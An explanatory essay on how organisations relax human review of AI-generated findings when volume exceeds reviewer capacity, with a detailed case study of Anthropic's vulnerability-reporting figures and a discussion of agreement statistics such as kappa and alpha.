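# Relaxing human review of AI findings when volume outgrows the reviewers

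## Why review falls behind, and what relaxing it can mean

Organisations use AI models to search large amounts of material for the few things that need action, such as software flaws, signs of cancer in scans or posts that break a platform's rules. Each reported result is a *finding*, and it may be wrong. The model that produces findings is the *finder*, and the person or model that decides whether they are correct is the *checker*. The usual safeguard is a human checker who reviews every finding before anyone acts on it.

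In software security that safeguard no longer keeps pace. Valsorda (2026), a former head of the Go programming language's security team, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that the bottleneck has moved from finding possible flaws to telling which of them are real. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that while they confirmed and filed the first flaw that Anthropic's model Claude had found in the Firefox browser, the model produced fifty more inputs that caused crashes. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record from before Anthropic's Mythos model.

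### What a reviewer does

Review usually combines several jobs. The outside firms that check findings for Anthropic (2026) reproduce each flaw, decide whether it is real, grade its severity and write the report for the people who maintain the affected code. Confirming that a flaw is real does not establish how severe it is. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026), who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, writes that the project now receives polished reports that are often correct about the bug and often wrong about whether it endangers anyone.

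The remaining job is to answer for the result. CNCF's *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), guidance from a foundation that hosts open-source projects, asks anyone who reports an AI-found flaw to have a human review the report, take personal responsibility for its quality and stay available for questions. A model could not take over this job even if it checked findings without error. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, points out that nobody can sanction an AI or hold it answerable for what it does.

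### Precision, recall and base rate

Suppose a finder examines 1,000 pieces of code, 50 of which contain a flaw. It reports 80 pieces as flawed, and 40 of those reports are correct.

| | Real flaw | No flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Not reported | 10 | 910 | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of examined items that are real cases, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of reported findings that are real, here 40 of 80, or 50%. *Recall* is the share of all real cases that the finder reported, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) uses "true positive rate" for precision among the findings that outside firms have reviewed, but statisticians normally use that phrase for recall.

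A reviewer who reads all 80 findings can measure precision but not recall, because the ten missed flaws are among the 920 items that nobody opens.

Precision also depends on the base rate. If the same finder runs on cleaner code, with 10 flaws in 1,000 pieces, it will catch 8 of them and raise about 42 false alarms, so its precision will drop from 50% to about 16%. Precision measured on one body of material is therefore a poor guide to precision on another until someone knows how common real cases are in each.

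Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading here. The finder in the table is right on 950 of 1,000 items, but so is a program that never reports anything. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) reject accuracy as a measure of model checkers because a checker can score well by rejecting everything when real cases are rare.

### The arithmetic of falling behind

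Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, an economics paper about who will be left to judge machine output, reduces the problem to one line. Let *G* be the number of findings in a period, *H* the hours that human checkers have, *t* the average human time that a finding needs, and *m* the share of checking that a machine can do by a mechanical check, meaning a test whose verdict needs no judgment, such as a reproduced crash. Then, up to a maximum of 1:

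share checked = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *H* / (*t* × *G*)

In Gan's example, mechanical checks cover 20% of findings and reviewers have time for half of the rest, so the share checked is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If 1,000 findings arrive in a week, mechanical checks settle 200. The other 800 need half an hour each, or 400 hours in total, but the reviewers have only 200 hours. They check 400 findings, which brings the total checked to 600.

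If the volume doubles while the staff stays the same, the human term halves and the share checked falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. In the weekly version, the number of checked findings rises from 600 to 800, but the number of unchecked ones triples from 400 to 1,200. To get back to 60%, the organisation would have to double its reviewer hours, halve the time per finding, or settle 800 of the 2,000 findings with mechanical checks. If mechanical checks could settle every finding, higher volume would not lower the share checked.

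The formula describes only capacity. As Gan notes, it leaves out how often unchecked output is wrong and how reviewers divide their attention. It also treats *t* as fixed, and there is reason to doubt that better finders will reduce it. According to Stenberg, each report takes curl hours to days, and good reports take longer than bad ones because nobody can dismiss them at a glance.

Hiring may only delay the point at which review falls behind. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, shows that if the review load grows by a constant percentage each year and capacity grows by a constant amount, the load eventually overtakes capacity, whatever the starting margin. At 30% annual growth, doubling an otherwise fixed staff delays this by 2.6 years. The result rests on assumed growth, and Naito limits it to places where anyone may submit, such as patent offices and journals. A hospital reading its own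 patients' scans largely controls its caseload, so its reviewers may well keep up.

Review capacity can also shrink. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) models scientific peer review, where reviewers volunteer their time according to how much they expect it to contribute to science. Once AI makes papers easy enough to produce, reviewer capacity and the stock of verified knowledge both tend to fall, even if an editor assigns every review optimally.

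An organisation with more findings than its reviewers can check ends up relaxing review even if it never decides to. Some findings wait or go unread, or each one gets a less thorough check. Naito cites evidence from patent offices that when examiners are promoted and get fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less often valid. The decline in review quality is hard to see from inside, because an office knows only about the errors it catches, and it catches fewer when it checks less carefully.

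Even diligent reviewers may check less as work piles up. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model reviewers as a queue. Once work arrives as fast as reviewers can clear it, waiting times grow without limit, and well before then, time spent on one item delays every item behind it. A sensible reviewer therefore checks only items whose apparent risk exceeds a threshold, and raises that threshold as the queue grows. In one worked case, risky items become more common, the queue lengthens, and the threshold rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%, so more items go unchecked even as more of them are risky. Some of the missed errors later return to the same team as repair work. This is a theoretical result, but it doesn't assume that people tire or grow complacent, which experiments suggest they also do.

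### The forms that relaxation takes

Teams can deliberately relax review in a few ways, which fail differently. We can compare them using the 80 findings from the table, 40 real and 40 false, and assuming reviewers have time for only 20.

They might draw the 20 at random and send the other 60 on unread. On average they will stop about ten false findings and let about thirty through, and a disastrous one is as likely to get through as a trivial one. The recipients have to deal with the false findings, for example when a maintainer spends a day hunting for a flaw that does not exist. But the random sample gives the organisation an unbiased estimate of how many of the unread findings are false.

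Or the reviewers can pick the 20 findings that look most serious, or those where the finder's confidence is lowest. Reid and colleagues recommend a version of this for AI agents, leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and irreversible, novel or doubtful ones to people. The US National Vulnerability Database, the government's catalogue of known software flaws, began prioritizing its entries in a similar way in April 2026. Its analysts had tried to add details such as severity scores to every entry, but Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes one of the database's computer scientists as saying that "our ability to keep up is just not there". SecurityWeek's *NIST Prioritizes NVD Enrichment for CVEs in CISA KEV, Critical Software* reports that under the new policy, flaws that attackers are known to exploit come first,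 and entries that meet none of the criteria don't get these details automatically. NIST (2026), the standards institute that runs the database, lets users write in to request a severity score for a flaw.

This kind of selection doesn't catch sorting errors, such as a serious flaw graded as minor or a false finding that the finder reported with confidence. The sorting has to happen before review, so it often relies on the finder's own grades. People whose problem looked unimportant must either notice what is missing and ask for it, or do the analysis themselves.

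A third possibility is to let a model check findings first and discard those it judges false, so that people read only the rest. This adds the risk that the model discards a real finding. Nie and colleagues limit the share of real items the checker may lose, then have it discard as many false ones as it can. They tested this on hard mathematics problems with known answers, using deliberately weak models and a limit of 5% on lost valid solutions. Repeated votes by one model removed 38% of the invalid solutions. A method in which the model proposes specific errors and then tests each one removed 70%.

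There is no reason to expect those rates to hold outside mathematics, but if they held for the 80 findings, the checker would discard 2 real findings and 28 false ones and leave 50 for people to read, which is still more than 20. The saving is larger where real cases are rarer. If one item in twenty is real, a reader goes through about 20 candidates for each real one without the checker and about 7 with it. Reviewers feel that benefit at once, but the loss of the two real flaws falls on whoever uses the software, and no complaint will ever be traced to the discarded findings.

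The same model could also check alone. At the same rates, 38 real and 12 false findings would go out, and no person would be in a position to notice the false findings it passed or the real ones it rejected. Far fewer false findings would get through than with no check, provided the checker does not share the finder's blind spots. Reid and colleagues warn that a model judge may make the same errors as the system it judges, and *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), on AI in research, argues that repeated agreement between models is not independent evidence.

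Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, is more hopeful about handing whole review tasks to software, but sets three conditions. The software must have access to the facts the decision needs, its verdicts must be reliable across the full range of cases, and someone must have given it authority to decide. In Canale's tests on synthetic company projects, the best model passed about 95% of single reviews but passed every review in a project only 77% of the time. A wrong verdict harms the recipients and the organisation, which remains accountable for an approval nobody there has read.

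Last, the organisation can make a *direct report*, which sends a finding to the party who must act on it without an independent human check. All 40 false findings go out at once, along with all 40 real ones. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says that a human researcher has generally confirmed what the company reports, but its programme also sends some findings directly to maintainers. Whether this is reasonable depends a good deal on the recipient. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, invited Ben Asher and colleagues to send their crash cases in bulk without validating each one, and its engineers can run a crash case themselves.

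Recipients who have not agreed and have nothing to run are worse off. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that 54 of 55 entries from one online code repository described flaws that an AI had invented, yet still reached the US database. Anyone who relies on the database then has to do the checking that the sender skipped. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft made the opposite choice and reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Whatever the reasons for dropping the rest, six groups of maintainers would otherwise have had to sift through the findings themselves.

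### Compared with what

Whether any of these steps is justified depends on how good the existing review is. Few organisations past their capacity have experts with ample time to read every finding, so although each step looks like a loss against that standard, the relevant comparison is with their overloaded review. To measure the quality of that review, Reid and colleagues suggest having people settle a set of past cases with enough time and resources, then seeing how many of the errors reviewers catch at their normal pace. A model checker that does worse than experts with ample time may still match reviewers working at that pace.

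Reviewers can instead keep their standard and let a backlog grow. Every finding they report is then accurate, but the unread pile contains real flaws. In security this delay is dangerous because, as Valsorda observes, attackers can run the same models and find the same flaws. The danger makes a quick unchecked report more attractive than a careful late one, unless the quick report would just wait in the recipients' queue. Canale would therefore count all the human hours, including the recipients', at the same output and quality, since removing a reviewer can move the work to somebody else.

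Comparing error rates alone can also mislead. If the error rate falls from 5% to 3% while volume doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, the number of errors rises from 50 to 60. Naito argues that this number matters more than the rate where single errors do grave harm, in response to the common defence of light review that AI errs less often than people do. The argument is strong in medicine or patent law and much weaker where a mistake wastes ten minutes of a maintainer's time.

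The evidence an organisation needs depends on which step it is considering and which alternative it is comparing that step with. Before sampling, it needs a limit on the errors it will tolerate in the findings it leaves unread. Before reviewing selectively, it needs proof that the grades used to select findings are right. If a model discards findings, someone has to search the discards and count the real ones. If a model is to check findings alone, the organisation must also know whether its mistakes coincide with the finder's. Before reporting findings directly, the organisation needs to know their precision for the material at hand and how many false alarms the recipient can handle.

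## Software vulnerability reports: a record of relaxed review

Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software is the best-documented case of an organisation sending out findings without independent review. Since May 2026 the company has published running counts of what its models found, what people reviewed and what went to maintainers. Anthropic compiles these counts itself, but outsiders have since compared some of its claims with maintainers' decisions.

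### April 2026: a promise of advance notice

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described how Claude finds and checks vulnerabilities. It appeared on 7 April, when Anthropic announced the Mythos model and Project Glasswing, its programme for using the model to secure important software. Claude first ranks a project's files by how likely they are to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies of the model then take one file each, propose a possible flaw and run the software to test for it. A final copy reads each bug report and assesses whether the bug is real and important. The most severe findings then went to human contractors, who at that time validated every report before Anthropic sent it.

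The contractors had reviewed 198 reports by then. Their severity rating (critical, high, medium or low) matched Claude's exactly in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if this agreement held for the remaining findings, those would include more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones. They added that they might eventually need to relax human review, and committed to "publicly stating any changes we will make to our processes in advance".

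The 89% is weaker support for relaxing review than it looks. It measures agreement on how severe a flaw is, but a maintainer who receives an unchecked report first needs to know whether the flaw exists. "Within one level" is also a generous standard, since it accepts a high rating that should have been medium, and that error often determines whether a flaw is fixed this week or eventually.

The April post's best evidence on whether findings are real covers one kind of flaw, memory errors. Most of the bugs it describes are of this kind, and a crash detector can confirm them mechanically. Anthropic had sent Mozilla 112 reports of Firefox flaws found by an earlier model, and all of them were real. Flaws in a program's logic, such as a missing permission check, often produce no crash.

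### May: lower ratings, and most reports unreviewed

Six weeks later, Anthropic reported many more verdicts. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, says Claude had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 candidate flaws as high or critical severity, and reviewers had checked 1,752 of those. Six outside security firms did most of the checking, and Anthropic did a little itself. The reviewers found that 1,587 of the flaws they checked (90.6%) were real, but they confirmed only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

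These results are hard to reconcile with the April figure. When a reviewer's rating exactly matches Claude's, a finding rated high stays high. The April reports came from the top of the severity ranking, so probably nearly all of them were rated high or critical. If the 89% rate had held, at least 89% of the 1,752 findings would have kept such a rating. False findings explain only part of the shortfall. While 165 findings were not real, another 493 were real but less serious than Claude had rated them, so only 69% of the real findings stayed high or critical. The first 198 may have been the clearest cases.

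Overrating adds lesser problems to the reviewers' queue, but the reviewers notice the mistake. Grading a serious flaw as minor is a worse error, and we can learn very little about it from Anthropic's figures because reviewers spend most of their time on findings with high grades.

The May figures also showed that Anthropic had already relaxed review on a large scale. Of the 1,596 reports it had sent maintainers, 1,129 (71%) were direct reports, and the other 467 had gone through review first. Anthropic labeled the direct reports on its public dashboard as sent at the maintainers' request and noted that they might contain false positives.

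In April the contractors were validating every report, so this was a change of process. The May update described the change only after the reports had gone out, which is hard to reconcile with a promise of advance notice. A mitigating factor is that the maintainers who had to deal with the reports had asked for them.

Claude had also rated the direct reports as less severe overall than the reviewed findings. It had rated only 175 of the 1,129 direct reports (about 15%) as high or critical, compared with about nine in ten of the 1,900 findings of all grades that reviewers had checked by then. The precision of 90.6% therefore describes findings that looked serious, unlike most of those that skipped review.

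The May numbers allow a rough estimate of how many less serious findings were real. Reviewers had confirmed 1,726 of the 1,900 findings. If those 1,900 include all 1,752 high-rated findings, the other 148 had lower ratings, and 139 of them were real. That 94% rate gives some support for sending such findings out unchecked, but the group is small, and Anthropic did not explain how it chose which lower-rated findings to review.

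Most candidates had received no review outside Anthropic. Echo, a software supply chain company, counted 21,119 of them in an analysis reported in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Echo used the dashboard's own totals, so its analysis does not independently test them. Reports had gone to 281 of the more than 1,000 projects that Anthropic had scanned.

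### What changed by November

The dashboard of 2 November allows a comparison over a little more than five months.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
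| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Reviewers checked about 4,500 findings in that time, while the models produced about 15,000 new candidates. The reviewed share rose from 8% to 17%, but the number of unreviewed candidates grew by half, to about 31,600.

Anthropic calls human triage and review the step that limits its pace, but the table suggests that reporting confirmed bugs to maintainers is a second limit. By November reviewers had confirmed 6,009 findings, of which only 1,862 had gone to maintainers through the reviewed route. That left 4,147, up from 1,259 in May. Some of these duplicate known problems and need no report, but Anthropic says many confirmed bugs are waiting because of limited capacity. It also limits reports to a pace that each project can sustain. Adding reviewers would not by itself get the waiting bugs reported faster.

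The share of reports that skipped review fell from 71% to 63%, although the number of such reports nearly tripled. Anthropic's explanation for skipping review changed more. In May, the company wrote that direct reporting happens when maintainers specifically request findings that nobody has triaged. By November, it had removed "at their request" from the label. It now writes that other vulnerabilities go to maintainers directly, without the same independent check, and that this "also happens when maintainers specifically request" it.

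The word "also" implies that some direct reports go to maintainers who did not ask for them. Anthropic does not break down the 3,225, so the number of unsolicited reports is unknown.

Projects that enrolled in Anthropic's OSS Scanner after its launch probably explain few of the direct reports. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced the service on 8 October, but the direct count was already higher on 2 October than it was a month later. OSS Scanner sends enrolled projects the model's findings without human review. Anthropic said it did this because it had more than 29,000 candidates and had been able to review about 6,000.

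The launch is the closest thing to the advance notice that Carlini and colleagues promised. Anthropic told the public about a form of unreviewed reporting as the service opened, and only maintainers who chose to enrol received those reports. For everyone else, the message in October was that nothing had changed. On the service's page, *OSS Scanner*, Anthropic says it sends its regular reports after human review and offers the scanner as an optional fast track.

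Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, was another chance to announce a change. It shortens the time between a report to maintainers and publication, and says the rest of the policy stays the same. It mentions findings without human review only to exempt them from the new deadlines.

In the policy, Anthropic now says only that a human researcher has "generally" confirmed what goes out, and that it aims to provide human-reviewed reports "where we can". If the November notice is accurate, this loose wording was already in place before it. The wording permits direct reports, but a maintainer reading it would be unlikely to guess that they make up almost two-thirds of the total. The April promise was firmer, and Anthropic appears never to have said publicly that it would start sending unreviewed findings to projects that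 had not requested them.

None of this shows that the direct reports were bad. The 94.2% "confirmed real" rate cannot settle whether they were, because it covers only the findings reviewers read, and reviewers read the serious-looking ones first. If that rate applied to the 3,225 direct reports, about 190 of them would be false. Maintainers collectively know the actual number, but Anthropic's public totals show how many reports maintainers answered and how many flaws they patched, not how many reports they rejected.

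### How maintainers rated the findings

Some of the maintainers' judgments are public, because Anthropic keeps a ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report. Each entry begins as a *hash*, a short code computed from the full description of the finding. The hash does not reveal the description, but once Anthropic publishes it, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. The description includes Claude's severity rating, which Anthropic records before any outside review, so the company cannot change the rating unnoticed after a maintainer disagrees.

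Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck has gone through this ledger several times. In June, his *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found only 27 fixed flaws in it. All 27 had entries in the public CVE catalogue of known flaws, but the ledger listed only 14 of those entries. By then, Anthropic had acknowledged that Claude rated severity higher than outside reviewers did.

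Anthropic's update to the ledger in late August allowed a larger comparison. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity looked at the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that highly. The maintainers therefore agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high or critical ratings.

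Garrity doesn't say how many findings had both ratings, and those findings are not a representative sample of the programme. Anthropic explains that a maintainer's rating usually comes from a published security advisory, so the comparison leaves out most findings that maintainers dismissed, ignored or had not yet reached. The dismissed ones would probably fare worse. The comparison also leaves out hard problems that take long to fix, which may be more serious than average.

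Maintainers are not neutral judges either, because a high rating on their own software is embarrassing and creates urgent work. But they know things that neither the model nor an outside firm can easily see, such as whether an attacker can reach the faulty code in normal use, and Anthropic's policy is generally to defer to them on severity. Garrity complains that Anthropic publishes none of the component scores behind the ratings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the raters disagree about how easy an attack is or about how much damage it would do.

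Agreement with the model was lower among judges more independent of Anthropic. The company's contractors agreed with the model on 89% of a first batch of findings. Outside firms upheld the high rating for 69% of the real findings in a larger batch, and maintainers upheld it for at most 56% of those with two ratings. Each group saw different findings, which could partly explain the decline. Still, an organisation that had relaxed review in April because of the 89% figure would have sent out many inflated severity ratings.

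Garrity also doubts the precision figure, which was 91.4% in August, because the ledger then contained 247 withdrawn or duplicate findings and only 202 fixed ones. This argument is weaker because Anthropic withdraws an entry not only when it retracts a finding, but also when the finding repeats a known issue or when someone edits the description, which creates a new hash. The low number of fixes also reflects how long fixing takes more than whether the flaws are real.

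A better reason for caution about the precision figure is that Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if the bug exists, even when someone has already reported it or the maintainer will never fix it because it poses no realistic threat. Those reports mostly waste a maintainer's time. The ledger also omits findings that the firms reject, since it lists only what Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Outsiders can check the ratings of published findings but cannot recompute the 94.2%.

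The published numbers are sometimes inconsistent. In the August update, Garrity found 421 patched findings on the dashboard but 202 in the ledger, and two different totals for CVE entries. Delays in publishing findings may explain part of these differences. Garrity suspects that AI helped compile the ledger and that people reviewed it too little.

Stenberg wrote about five findings that Mythos had reported in curl. According to Garrity's summary, three were false, one was a bug with no security consequence, and one was a vulnerability.

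If nine in ten findings were real in every project, a batch of five would contain three or more false ones less than 1% of the time. Curl therefore seems to fit the programme's average poorly, perhaps because so many people had already searched its code that the base rate of real flaws was low. But Anthropic has reported findings to hundreds of projects, so a few batches this bad would occur by chance, and people heard about this one because Stenberg writes in public. Five findings from one project cannot overturn a rate based on thousands, but they do show that the average may be little help in predicting what a particular maintainer will receive.

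### Why recipients may want unchecked reports

Some recipients prefer to do the checking themselves. Mozilla, the clearest example, invited Anthropic to send crash cases in bulk, even those Anthropic was not sure were relevant to security. Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent the 112 reports that later proved real.

Conditions at Mozilla were unusually good for relaxing review. Mozilla could run every crash case, and it employs people to review findings. Before it agreed to take unchecked findings, it had looked at several that Anthropic had validated by hand. It also accepted in advance that some crashes would turn out to be harmless, and even a false alarm about security gave it a bug to fix.

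Other maintainers have come to a similar view. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on widely used encryption software. Arapov calls the AI reports of 18 months earlier "appalling" but says Anthropic's, including raw model output, are as good as those people send and sometimes better. Reports with a working exploit, which demonstrates the attack, are the most welcome because an engineer can verify them at once.

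Before launching OSS Scanner, Anthropic also had penetration testers, specialists who break into systems with permission, assess 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version, covering 48 projects. The testers judged that 85 met the company's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid.

This is the most relevant evidence Anthropic has given for direct reporting, because it tests the output that maintainers will receive. Of the 97 findings, 96 were real, so a human check would have removed only one false finding, though it would also have spared maintainers the 11 duplicates. The test covered only findings with the two highest ratings, and most of the direct reports in May had lower ones. Anthropic warns that the scanner can overstate severity or misread a project's security assumptions.

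The other argument for sending findings out early is that someone else may fix the flaw during the delay. In the August ledger, Garrity counted 18 published findings that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, so any effort spent preparing those reports was wasted. Garrity also mentions an OpenSSL flaw that another company, AISLE, found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

Attackers may also find a flaw while it waits, as Valsorda warned. Anthropic says it shortened the deadlines because different parties increasingly find the same bugs as models improve. In June Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to send out all its candidates at its pace until then, and most of the reports it had sent by that point had skipped review.

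Thousands of confirmed findings were still waiting after passing human review, so the 18 early patches don't prove that review caused the delay. Direct reporting helps most when a maintainer has time to deal with a finding now and Anthropic has nobody free to check it.

### The work that lands on maintainers

In its May update, Anthropic wrote that several maintainers had said they were severely short of capacity, and that some had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes. High- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 such bugs that Anthropic estimated it had reported.

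Companies that scan their own code patch vulnerabilities faster than open-source projects do. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a commercial scanning tool, its customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source reports go through a disclosure process to maintainers who are often volunteers. If that is right, removing the human check shortens only one part of the delay, which may not be the longest part for an overloaded project.

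The share of reports that maintainers acknowledged fell from 91% in May to 71% in November. Maintainers have had less time to answer the newer reports, so the share may partly recover. But Anthropic also links the number of acknowledgements to the growing volume of security findings that maintainers receive from all sources. An acknowledgement means only that somebody replied, and the figures do not separate direct reports from reviewed ones.

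Duplicate reports add to the load. In its November update, Anthropic lowered its totals for reports sent, reports acknowledged and direct reports, mainly because many reported findings duplicated its other findings, so some maintainers had received the same bug more than once. The total for reviewed reports did not fall. This is consistent with reviewers catching duplicates before reports go out, although new reviewed reports could have offset a similar correction.

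Inflated severity ratings also take up maintainers' time. Those who can't fix everything use the ratings to choose what to fix first. If about half of the findings rated high or critical deserve a lower rating, the ratings don't help much, and they have to assess severity themselves, which is the slow part of the work. Stenberg's account of curl, where even good reports take hours or days, suggests that a correct finding with the wrong rating can take nearly as much time as a false one.

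OSS Scanner deals with some of these problems by limiting who receives its reports. Anthropic intends it for projects that already keep up with their verified high- and critical-severity reports and have room for more. Maintainers choose to enroll, can specify which inputs an attacker could control and how to rate severity, and can pause the reports or leave. These conditions make direct reporting much easier to defend, but they don't protect a project that gets a direct report without enrolling.

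Maintainers will soon have less time to handle vulnerability reports that people have reviewed. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that, from January 2027, Anthropic will publish high- and critical-severity flaws 30 days after reporting them and other flaws after 45 days, down from 90 days for both. If a maintainer doesn't answer, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

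Severity will then help set the deadline, so a wrong rating could give a maintainer 15 fewer days. Anthropic can extend the time for fixes that are unusually hard to make or deploy. It has not always kept to its own timetable. In June, Garrity counted ten findings past the 90-day limit and still unpublished. In November, Anthropic said it was holding overdue high- and critical-severity reports and would give their maintainers another 30 days.

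Findings without human review are exempt from the new deadlines, and Zorz notes that Anthropic did not say which deadline they follow instead. Pogorelec reports that unreviewed OSS Scanner findings had no mandatory 90-day deadline under the old terms either. If Anthropic later validated one, a 90-day period could begin when it told the maintainers. The exemption spares projects the pressure to fix a false or overrated finding before publication. It also means that a real flaw can stay unfixed indefinitely, without any warning to the software's users, unless somebody reviews it.

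## Agreement studies: what a match with human reviewers shows

When Carlini and colleagues raised the possibility of relaxing human review, they cited contractors' agreement with Claude's severity ratings on 89% of reports. People who argue for handing checking to a model usually add that the model agrees with experts about as often as experts agree with each other. If so, replacing one of the experts with the model seems to make the review no worse.

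*InsightPro* (2026), a paper on AI systems that generate research ideas, cites agreement with human experts as support for using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a judge. Three experts scored 72 ideas on six criteria without knowing which system had produced each idea. The average correlation between experts was 0.57, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. GPT-6 Astra's correlation with the experts was 0.59.

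The argument works best where expert opinion is the only standard, as it may be for the promise of a research idea. But a software flaw exists or doesn't, whatever the reviewers think. A study that treats expert verdicts as correct can't detect mistakes that the experts and the model both make. Correlation also can't reveal uniform overrating, because a judge that scored every idea one point higher than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them. That would be a serious omission for severity ratings, where overrating is the main complaint.

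### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

*Raw agreement* is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose an expert and a model each rate 200 vulnerability reports as "high" or "lower" severity, with these invented results:

| | Model: high | Model: lower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: high | 159 | 11 | 170 |
| Expert: lower | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

They agree on 178 reports, or 89%. But each of them calls 85% of the reports high, so they would often agree even if they handed out their ratings at random. Both would say "high" 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of the time and "lower" 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of the time, which makes 74.5% agreement by chance. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters filled:

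kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.89 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.57. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) repeats a common convention that values above 0.6 count as high agreement and values below 0.4 as poor.

The correction matters because a model that rated every report "high" without reading it would agree with this expert 85% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

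*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For the 200 reports, Krippendorff's alpha is also about 0.57. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) presents alpha as a measure of how far we can trust data from observers or instruments. It is more flexible than Cohen's kappa because it can handle more than two raters, missing ratings and ordered grades. With ordered grades, confusing "critical" with "low" should count as a bigger disagreement than confusing "critical" with "high".

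Kappa's main drawback is that it depends on the base rate. Two raters who are each right on 90% of yes-or-no items, and who make their mistakes independently, will agree on 82% of items whatever the base rate. If half of the items are real cases, their kappa is 0.64, but if only 5% are, it drops to 0.25, even though the raters are equally accurate in both situations. A kappa from one body of material therefore can't serve as a standard for another.

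In *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (2026), two reviewers checked labels that an automated process had given to 200 conversations in which people might be seeking legal help. They agreed 96.5% of the time on whether the conversation sought legal guidance, with a kappa of 0.93. They agreed almost as often, 94.9% of the time, on whether the topic label was correct, but kappa was only 0.56 because 94% of their judgments were "correct".

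Some statisticians conclude that kappa is the wrong measure for such data. Zec and colleagues had three people classify 57 clinical trials by whether they randomised individuals or whole communities. Observed agreement was 84% and kappa was 0.04. They recommend Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and was 0.88 for the same trials.

I would not go that far, is what a cautious statistician might answer, because the low kappa has a real cause.

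One of the three people put no trials in the "community" group, while the others put four and six there, so they hardly agreed on which trials were unusual. AC1 can stay high despite this kind of failure. It is 0.85 for the invented severity ratings and still 0.83 for the model that rates everything "high". A measure that barely separates these two cases is a poor choice for deciding whether a model can replace a reviewer. It is safest to publish the full table of verdicts, so that readers can calculate whatever they need.

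### What 89% of 198 supports

Even a well-chosen measure of agreement is an estimate from a limited number of items. For 89% agreement on 198 reports, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 93%. That interval accounts only for sampling error, and only if the reports were drawn at random from the findings in question.

But Carlini and colleagues sent the most severe findings to the contractors, so at best the interval describes other findings from the top of the ranking. It doesn't cover the thousands of less severe candidates, and reviewing more reports from the top would narrow the interval without making it apply to them.

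In smaller studies, the uncertainty interval can be too wide to support the conclusion. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. The model judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The paper concludes that the judge agrees with an expert more often than two experts agree with each other. But the interval around the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, so the data are also compatible with a rate slightly below the experts' 58%.

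### Reviewers who see the model's answer first

People who see a suggested answer before giving their own tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call *anchoring*. If reviewers see the model's answer first, an agreement study partly measures how much that answer influenced them.

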